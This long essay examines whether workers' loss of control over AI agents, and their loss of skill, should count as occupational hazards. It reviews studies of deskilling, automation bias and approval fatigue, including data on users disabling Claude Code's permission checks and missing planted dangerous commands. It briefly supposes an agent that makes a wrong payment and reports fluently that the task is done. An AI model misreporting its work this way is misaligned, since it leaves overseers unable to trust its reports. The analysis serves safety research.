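# Treating loss of human control and deskilling from AI agents as occupational hazards

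## Occupational hazards, AI agents and the meanings of control

Occupational safety and health (OSH) is the law and practice of preventing harm to people from work. It has long covered machinery, chemicals and falls, and in recent decades it has also covered stress and other effects of how employers organise work. AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through several steps with limited human direction, create a new problem for OSH. Workers who hand tasks to an agent may lose some control over the work and some of the skill to do it themselves, and over time they may stop noticing the agent's mistakes. If those losses count as occupational hazards, employers have to look for them and act on them, as they would with an unguarded saw.

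Whether loss of control and deskilling count as occupational hazards remains open, and OSH specialists have only begun to work on the question. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, an article for safety practitioners, Sadowski (2025) judged OSH research on AI to be in its infancy and advised starting with the field's existing tools. Researchers made progress on nanotechnology this way. They recognized that nanomaterials are chemicals, which they already knew how to assess, and extended their methods to cover what was new.

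### Hazard, risk and the employer's cycle

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. An open roof edge is a hazard because someone could fall and break a leg or die. A roofer who works beside that edge every day faces a much higher risk than an engineer who goes up once a year to check an aerial.

A psychosocial hazard is a feature of the design or management of work that can harm mental or physical health, usually through stress. For example, a call-centre worker's software might put through the next call the moment the last one ends. The hazard is her lack of say over the pace, and the harm might be burnout. According to EU-OSHA, the European Union's safety agency, psychosocial hazards act through work-related stress, unlike a fall from height, which injures directly. This stress can bring on anxiety, exhaustion and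 sleep problems, and can contribute to muscle and joint disorders. Because there is no single moment of injury, the cause is harder to trace, but the risk still depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Employers manage both kinds of hazard in a cycle, which safety law in many countries requires them to follow. They identify the hazards, assess the risk from each, put measures in place, and review whether the measures are effective, starting again when the work changes. In a warehouse with forklift trucks, an employer might identify the collision hazard by walking round the floor and reading past incident reports. To assess the risk, the employer would find out how often trucks and people on foot cross paths, and at what speed. Introducing a self-driving truck would restart the cycle. As Sadowski points out, the collision hazard stays the same, but the risk changes, and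 so do the measures needed.

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures largely by how little they rely on people behaving well. The highest-ranked measure is eliminating the hazard, for instance by rearranging the storage so that no truck has to cross the floor. Substitution comes next (a lighter, slower truck), and then redesign, such as a barrier between the trucks' lane and the walkway. Instruction, such as training, signs or a rule about looking both ways, ranks lower because tired workers may miss a sign but are still protected by a barrier. High-visibility vests and other protective equipment come last. The most obvious safeguard for AI agents, telling workers to check the output carefully, is an instruction, so it ranks low.

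Sadowski reasons that because software has no physical substance, an algorithm cannot create a new physical hazard on its own. It can only raise or lower the risk from the trucks, chemicals or machines it directs. But an algorithm can directly cause psychosocial hazards by changing people's tasks, skills and relations at work. Sadowski's list of features that deserve a safety officer's attention already includes deskilling and over-trust, in which a worker fails to halt an algorithm that is doing something harmful. An employer can address some of these hazards by changing the work around the system, but changing the software usually requires the vendor.

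### What an agent does

Suppose a supplier emails an accounts clerk to complain about an unpaid invoice. The department has a fixed program that compares each invoice with its purchase order, releases the payment if the totals agree and puts the invoice in a queue if they do not. This invoice is in the queue, and the program can do nothing more with it. If the clerk pastes the email and the invoice into a chatbot, it can suggest why the totals might differ and draft a reply. She still looks up the delivery, decides what the firm owes, changes the ledger and sends the email herself.

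With an agent, the clerk types one sentence asking it to sort out the complaint. The agent searches the mailbox for the correspondence, opens the invoice and the purchase order, checks the warehouse records, and finds that the supplier billed for 500 boxes but delivered 450. It works out the amount owed, edits the ledger, schedules a payment for 450 boxes, asks the supplier for a credit note for the rest, and reports in two lines that the matter is closed. The clerk has only made a request and read a summary, so if the agent looked at the wrong delivery, the money may leave the account before she has any reason to suspect a mistake.

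Delegation means handing an agent a task that the worker would otherwise do, while the worker or employer stays answerable for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, treats unreliable agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

The boundary between chatbot and agent is blurred in practice. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at OpenAI, studied the use of the company's agent, Codex. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns with Codex used at least one external tool, such as a file system or a web browser, compared with 21.9% of turns with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A safety officer therefore learns little from a product's name, and more from which files, accounts or machines the system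 can alter and whether a person checks the changes before it makes them.

### How many people use AI at work

In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily at work, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running survey indicator, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers used AI for work at least once a month. Its online sample of 20,275 workers, surveyed between June and August, was not random and included the self-employed, but the result falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures, as expected.

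Most AI use does not involve delegating work to agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 51% of AI users used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 16% for automation. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in November that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in their mental effort.

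Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), based on a July survey of 1,106 employed adults, is more relevant. A fifth of respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team once gave to a coworker or contractor. This differs from delegation as defined above because it excludes work that people used to do themselves, and the question did not distinguish agents from chatbots. Workers in the survey used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but the survey does not show whether this was because the outputs were good or because workers did not check them carefully.

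The best figures on agent use come from Johnston and colleagues, and they cover only one vendor. Among people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, 17.3% of those with business accounts had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Each week, over 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point, which meant supervising several streams of work. Agent users are still a small group compared with the half of US employees who use AI at all. Employers who want to know which of their staff use agents will have to ask, because a count of software licences will not show it.

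### Three meanings of control

People who discuss AI at work use "control" in at least three senses, besides the occupational safety sense, in which "a control" is any measure against a hazard.

*Job control* is how far workers can use their skills and decide how to do their own work. OSH researchers have studied it for decades as a psychosocial factor. The call-centre worker lacks job control, a condition EU-OSHA describes as having little part in decisions and no influence over the allocation, amount or pace of work.

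*Operational control* is the practical ability to understand, stop, correct or override an agent, so a stop button is only part of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that this takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The accounts clerk must therefore be able to see which delivery the agent looked at, judge that it was the wrong one, and recall the payment. If she loses any one of these abilities, she loses control of the outcome. She also needs requisite variety, a term the paper borrows from cybernetics, which means enough capacity, including reaction time, to cope with whatever goes wrong. She does not have that capacity when she has 300 payments to approve before lunch, however good she is at accounts.

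Here, oversight capacity means the skill, attention, time and authority that people in that loop need to catch and correct an agent's errors. Deskilling means losing a skill through disuse, or never acquiring it, because an agent does the task. It reduces the skill people have for oversight.

A worker can have job control without operational control, or the reverse. The clerk may choose freely when to use the agent and how to arrange her day without knowing what it does to the ledger. A colleague may have a full log of the agent's actions and the power to reverse every one, but spend the day approving them at a pace someone else sets. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level of goals, so the clerk may have lost control while her firm, which audits the accounts each quarter, has not.

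In AI safety research, *loss of control* usually means something much larger than a workplace hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Other definitions are closer to the workplace. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people cede control passively, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how competitive pressure and strong trust could bring this about by leading people to delegate important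 decisions to AI. An accounts department that has stopped checking its agent looks like a small case of this. But by the International Report's assessment, the step from many such departments to a society that cannot govern its AI systems is highly speculative.

The relevant kinds of control are job control and operational control. Both depend on how an employer arranges work, which a safety inspector can examine.

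### Managing by AI and delegating to AI

Most OSH writing and law on AI deals with a different arrangement, in which software manages the worker. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a paper for the International Labour Organization, distinguishes AI that automates workers' tasks from AI that replaces or supports managers in hiring, scheduling, monitoring and supervision. Specialists call the second kind algorithmic management. The paper covers robots, algorithmic management and digital systems that monitor safety, and the harms it examines most closely are surveillance, lost autonomy and excessive data collection. This emphasis is understandable. In a survey the paper cites of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, 74% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees.

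A clerk who delegates work to an AI agent gives it orders rather than taking them, so protections against an algorithmic boss do little for her. For example, a right to have a human review decisions about her pay does not help her find a wrong entry in the ledger.

Some workplaces have both arrangements. An employer can use the log of an agent's work to count how many approvals each clerk gives per hour, then raise the target. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. This is a correlation, and busy firms may adopt AI sooner, but higher targets would leave less time to check the agent's work.

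Workers who stay involved in a task can still lose skill and oversight, and the danger may arise mainly in such arrangements. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks. The erosion of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3% of the scenarios, mostly ones in which an agent supports a worker instead of doing the task alone. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The scenarios give employers specific risks to look for, but they are imagined, so the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs.

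Two questions follow for OSH law. The first is whether its rules can cover these harms. A clerk who has lost the skill of reading a ledger has no injury to report and may feel less stress than before. If she misses an error, the cost falls on the firm or its supplier, whereas the same lapse in a hospital pharmacy could poison a patient. The second question is whether the rules can compel employers to preserve oversight capacity, which means paying for skill and checking time that will seem wasted whenever the agent is right.

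## Establishing whether delegation weakens workers' skills

A worker representative who says that an AI agent is weakening the accounts department's skills will need a test of what people can do without the agent, because the department's output will look as good as ever, or better, while the agent is running. Several research groups have run such tests, mostly with tools much simpler than agents. Their results are stronger for people learning a task than for people who already know it.

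### Two routes to deskilling

Suppose the accounts clerk reconciled ledgers by hand for fifteen years and now delegates almost all of that work. She may lose the skill, and a trainee who joins next spring and never reconciles a ledger himself may never gain it. *Never-skilling*, a trade-press article in The Next Web, uses the new term in its title for the trainee's problem and keeps "deskilling" for the clerk's. An employer has to worry about both, because either could leave the department with nobody who can tell that the agent looked at the wrong delivery.

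Losing a skill and never learning it require different evidence. To show that the clerk has lost skill, researchers compare her unaided work before and after the agent arrives. The trainee had no skill to measure beforehand, so they compare him with a similar trainee who learned without the agent. An experiment on students therefore provides little evidence about whether experienced workers lose their skills.

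### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why leaving skills unused is dangerous in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which are mostly the routine ones. The human operator is left to watch the system and take over when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Taking over is harder than the old daily work, but operators learned to handle hard cases by handling many ordinary ones, which the machine now does.

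Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the irony applies to AI agents. As they restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, until the operator is least prepared when it matters most. In the accounts department, the agent might settle 98 of every 100 invoices and pass the clerk the two it can't resolve, such as a disputed credit note and a delivery split across two orders. She could once untangle such cases because she had seen thousands of routine ones. A better agent that passed her only one invoice in a thousand would give her even less practice.

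Bainbridge's reasoning assumes that skills fade without practice, and fast enough to matter, which only measurement can establish. Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

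The study was small, concerned autopilot use, and had no record of how well the same pilots flew before they relied on automation. Still, its results are a bad sign for office work, because the pilots retained the mental part of flying less well than the rest, and an agent takes over the mental part of a task.

### What experienced workers lose

The best-known evidence that AI erodes existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided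 examinations from the three months before the software was installed with those from the three months after.

Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of about a fifth. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they had the skill to begin with. The decline matters to patients because removing adenomas prevents cancer. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found before its introduction, though that difference could be chance.

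However, the study had no control group, and the centres changed in other ways during it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might find less with or without AI. The steepest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, where some decline was likely anyway if those rates had been unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for workload in the same way.

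The decline was also oddly fast, since a doctor with 28 years' experience would not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software left the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, they had lost attention more than skill. A missed growth is as bad for the patient either way, but an employer would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

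Several doctors replied in the same journal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the original study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but disputed its meaning, suggesting that the doctors might simply be putting their effort elsewhere. Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping, as though they were waiting for the software to show them where to look. In their published response, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

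Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection aid, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. Given the margin of error, there could still have been a modest loss, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

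The trials may not contradict each other. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the aid by the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once people stop using the tool. Most employers who introduce an agent intend to keep it, so the Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of office staff who delegate on most days and have to work without the agent on a few.

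But a third study also had doctors working with and without the aid over the same period, and it found no decline either. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, reports that Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved in their unaided work, and weaker ones stayed the same. The study took place at a single centre, and the research team included people who had developed the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and called it an early signal, which seems about right.

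A randomised trial outside medicine points the other way. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then set both groups a task without it. Raters scored the work without knowing who had written it, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part, and that those who had used the tool did better on this task than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or badly. Autor and colleagues took this to mean that the tool had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

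A safety officer can reasonably say that experienced staff may do worse without AI after relying on it, but the evidence does not show that they usually do.

### What learners fail to acquire

The evidence that delegation weakens skills is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the entire answer. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower and had not, on average, finished the tasks significantly faster.

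The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. People who oversee AI-written code need debugging more than almost any other skill the quiz covered. More than half the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so experienced workers as well as beginners risk failing to learn when they take on an unfamiliar task with AI.

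Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of how people used the assistant. The four who simply had it write the code were the quickest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven others asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took two or three minutes longer and averaged 65%. Two people generated the code first, then questioned the assistant until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious developers may just have been better learners. The quiz also came straight after the task, so the size of the gap a month later is unknown.

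Classrooms show a similar pattern. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which they controlled the kind of help that nearly a thousand high-school students got during mathematics practice. Yao reports that access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. The form of the help caused the students' failure to learn, and an employer or a vendor can change that form.

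Even brief use of an AI assistant can affect how well people then work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the assistant was removed without warning. In the better-controlled of the two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so some may have seen no reason to try once the assistant was gone. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the result has more to do with missed practice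 and reduced effort than with lasting loss of skill.

Surveys provide weaker evidence for similar conclusions. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort when using generative AI, and frequent users tended to think less critically. Such surveys can't show whether AI weakened people's thinking or people who dislike effort use more AI.

Some learners gain skill from working with AI. Yao describes a call centre where an AI assistant suggested replies to workers. During outages, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned from the suggestions. In a legal experiment that Midwest Frontier AI describes, participants played law-firm associates and worked through legal sources on an unfamiliar subject. Those who had AI for that step did better on the next one, when nobody had it. In *The implementation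 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a Polish study, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six people.

Whether the results are good or bad seems to depend on whether the learner still does the thinking. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found that heavy use of AI was associated with good results even among people who paid little attention to the task. Once the AI was removed, people who had stayed engaged did substantially better. An employer who looks only at finished work would not anticipate this difference.

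### Agents and longer use

All of these experiments used chat assistants, drafting tools or detection aids. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because they leave the worker less to do, whereas a person who has to write questions for a chatbot at least thinks about the problem while typing.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent directly. It gave 54 computer-science students up to fifty minutes to build a web game based on noughts and crosses. Some students worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. The agent group finished sooner and more accurately, but did much worse on twelve questions about the code they had just handed in. Although they saw every edit, could reject it, and had the agent's summary of its work, they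 learned less from reviewing the code than they would have from writing it.

The students then had to add features to the game with only the limited chatbot. Those from the agent group started with better code but finished only slightly ahead, and they were behind once the researchers adjusted for the head start. Beginners who used the agent had also submitted work as accurate as the experts' but understood it less, so a manager who judged them by their output would have overestimated their skill.

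Balepur and colleagues studied one afternoon's work on one program, which doesn't show what happens to a skill over a career. They measured whether people understood their own code, which is narrower than being able to program, and they compared the agent with a chatbot, not with working alone. But their measure is still relevant to the accounts clerk, who doesn't understand what the agent has just done when she reads her two-line report.

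Studies of longer use are weaker in another way, because the researchers did not control who used AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) tracked developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developers began working in programming languages they had not used before, and the shift lasted. The data can't show whether they learned the new languages or left them to the agent, in which case they are now responsible for code they can't read.

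Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of debugging. Among ordinary users, those with stronger traces improved their contest ratings somewhat more slowly, with a shortfall of about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. In one of those contests, a shift towards AI-style practice was associated with slightly better team scores. Yao argues that the qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI solve their practice problems. However, the traces are only indirect evidence of AI use, and nobody supervises contests on Codeforces, so the ratings may also reflect some help from AI.

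Nobody seems to have measured workers' unaided skill after months of delegating to an agent, perhaps partly because AI researchers have not been looking. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. The claim that agents cause long-term skill loss is still extrapolated from studies of simpler tools and single sessions. This is reasonable, since an agent removes more practice than a chatbot does, but a lawyer making the claim should expect the other side to point out that it is an extrapolation.

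### Whether the lost skill still matters

Workers have always lost skills to machines, mostly without regret. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, and this hasn't made bridges worse. If a tool does part of a job reliably, people can spend the time they once used to practise that part on something more useful. Van de Sande and colleagues make this argument about endoscopy and call the change skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might spend more care exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They compare this to the changes brought by calculators and autopilot.

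This is surely right about many skills, and an employer should not have to preserve a skill just because workers used to have it. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because a developer can fix a syntax error with a quick search.

Van de Sande and colleagues write, however, that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Mitchell and colleagues, who are far more pessimistic about agents, also want organisations to preserve the skills of the people overseeing them. The two groups therefore disagree less than they appear to, because both would ask whether someone still needs the skill to supervise the system or take over from it.

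Calculators pass this test easily. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, most errors come from the person pressing the keys, and people still learn enough arithmetic at school to notice an absurd answer. An agent, however, can pay the wrong amount and report in fluent prose that the task is done. The mathematics experiment also suggests that employers cannot count on schools to teach the underlying skill if students are using the same tools there. Autopilot is a poor example to offer as reassurance, because pilots still have to be able to fly the aircraft and aviation has rules to keep them in practice.

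A more serious version of the objection is that agents are improving quickly and software can check some of their work. Where an automatic test catches every error that matters, a human reviewer's skill adds nothing, and the employer can let it lapse. Likewise, if the accounts department can safely wait a day for the agent to come back, perhaps only one or two people need to be able to do the job by hand. But an employer who relies on this argument has to stop counting human review as a safeguard, and can't tell an inspector that a person checks every payment.

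The clerk in the accounts department doesn't need to remember the keyboard shortcuts for posting an entry, but as long as she is responsible for the payments, she does need to know how an invoice, a delivery note and a ledger should agree. The trainee has to learn this.

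## Establishing whether workers still catch agents' errors

An accounts clerk who knows exactly how an invoice, a delivery note and a ledger should agree can still approve a wrong payment because she is tired, has forty more approvals to get through, or accepts an answer that looks right. The evidence that skilled people miss the errors of machines they supervise is older and much stronger than the evidence that AI erodes their skill.

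To tell whether a clerk can't spot errors or only misses them when reviewing an agent's work, an employer can give her a faulty invoice and its records without the agent or its proposed answer. If she can't find the discrepancy, she has lost the skill or never had it, and she needs practice. If she finds it in a minute but approved one just like it from the agent the day before, practice will help little, and the employer has to change how she reviews the agent's work. The Polish endoscopists may have had this second problem, as the researchers suspected.

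### How a competent worker misses an error

Take the supplier who billed for 500 boxes but delivered 450. This time the agent looks up the previous month's delivery by mistake, finds that it was 500, and asks the clerk to approve payment in full. The quantities on her screen all match, so she can catch the error only by noticing that the delivery note is from the previous month.

A clerk who checks an agent's invoices is watching for rare mistakes, which people do badly. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a pointer for an occasional double jump missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. If the agent makes one such mistake in 200 invoices, the clerk could go days with none to find. Her vigilance will probably fall even if she distrusts the agent.

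Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it is usually right. This is sensible within limits. For example, few people re-add a column that a spreadsheet has totalled. But a clerk who came to trust an agent on ordinary invoices will also check unusual ones less, and she can't know that an invoice is unusual until she checks it.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, weakens the check. If the clerk had worked out the payment herself, she would have gone to the delivery records and picked the right month. Instead she starts from the agent's 500 and looks for a reason to doubt it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

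She has also lost some situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. When she handled complaints herself, she would have spoken to the warehouse and remembered that this supplier had run short. Now she sees the invoice without that background. She could work out what happened from the records, but nothing prompts her to.

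The agent may well have kept a full record of its searches, the files it opened and its reasoning. Reading all of it could take longer than doing the job by hand, so the clerk reads the summary. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) points out that when several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input. The error may therefore have entered well before the step that the clerk sees. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts with this much material. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

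Finally, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This differs from the drop in vigilance that comes from having too little to do, but a clerk could experience both in one day, with a quiet morning and a hundred requests after lunch.

A bookkeeper who still knows accounts can miss an agent's errors because her attention has lapsed, because the agent's figure has anchored her judgment, or because she is tired from handling too many requests. A refresher course in bookkeeping would fix none of these problems. A break might restore her vigilance, working out her own figure first would weaken the anchor, and fewer requests would reduce her fatigue, but none of these measures would bring back a lost skill.

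### Experiments with failing automation and wrong advice

Much of the early research came from aviation and process control. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong, also persisted despite training and instructions, so telling staff to check carefully is unlikely to be enough on its own.

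In one of the experiments the review draws on, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simple simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. The difference disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

A more reliable agent can be safer for an employer than an erratic one, even if workers catch a smaller share of its errors. If an erratic agent makes ten errors in every thousand payments and an alert clerk catches eight, two get through. If a better agent makes only one error in a thousand and a complacent clerk catches a third of those, fewer than one per thousand gets through on average. This changes if the rarer errors are also much larger, so a safety officer needs to know the number and size of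 the errors that remain as well as the share that people catch.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the situation awareness of people making navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. After the failure, participants who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as everyone else but understood less of what those facts meant. Participants whose system had left them part of the decision did better. The fully automated group had lost awareness rather than skill, because one session is too short for anyone to forget how to navigate.

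Medicine provides the clearest tests of whether workers catch wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified only 20% correctly, and the most experienced 46%. Experience helped a great deal, which is a reason to preserve skill, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong.

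*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) also measured how well people did without AI. In the study, 457 US clinicians judged the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Alone, they were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised that by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had led to the biased model's answer, which should have revealed that it was relying on the wrong parts of the image. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference from the 11-point drop could have been due to chance. An employer who buys an agent because it explains its answers shouldn't assume that staff will catch more of its mistakes.

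Survey evidence suggests that workers who trust AI but doubt their own ability may be most at risk of missing its errors. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not count missed errors. Someone who trusts a good tool with a trivial task may also be right to think less about it. Still, a trainee who trusts the agent more than himself fits the pattern and is also the least able to correct it.

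### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on whether workers catch software agents' errors come from coding, mostly because vendors can count what users click. Claude Code long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of whether users catch errors, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

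Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but about five in six testers missed the command even when it came early, so breaks could not have prevented most of the misses.

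The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode, in which a separate AI check, rather than the user, reviews each action. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. An employer can't safely assume that accounts staff would catch only 13.6% of dangerous payments or that they would catch nearly all of them, but could find out by running a similar test with planted errors.

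When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, the same users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so this doesn't measure how well people find mistakes. But it does suggest that people who click through requests will still think when they can see the whole job and have a real choice to make, whereas a lost skill would not return so easily.

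Some users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A firm may therefore have a written procedure that requires a person to approve every action, even though its staff no longer see the requests.

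An earlier Anthropic study may suggest the opposite. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Perhaps they were watching the whole run instead of approving each step, and intervening when it went wrong. If so, they may have been supervising better than someone who approves two hundred actions a day.

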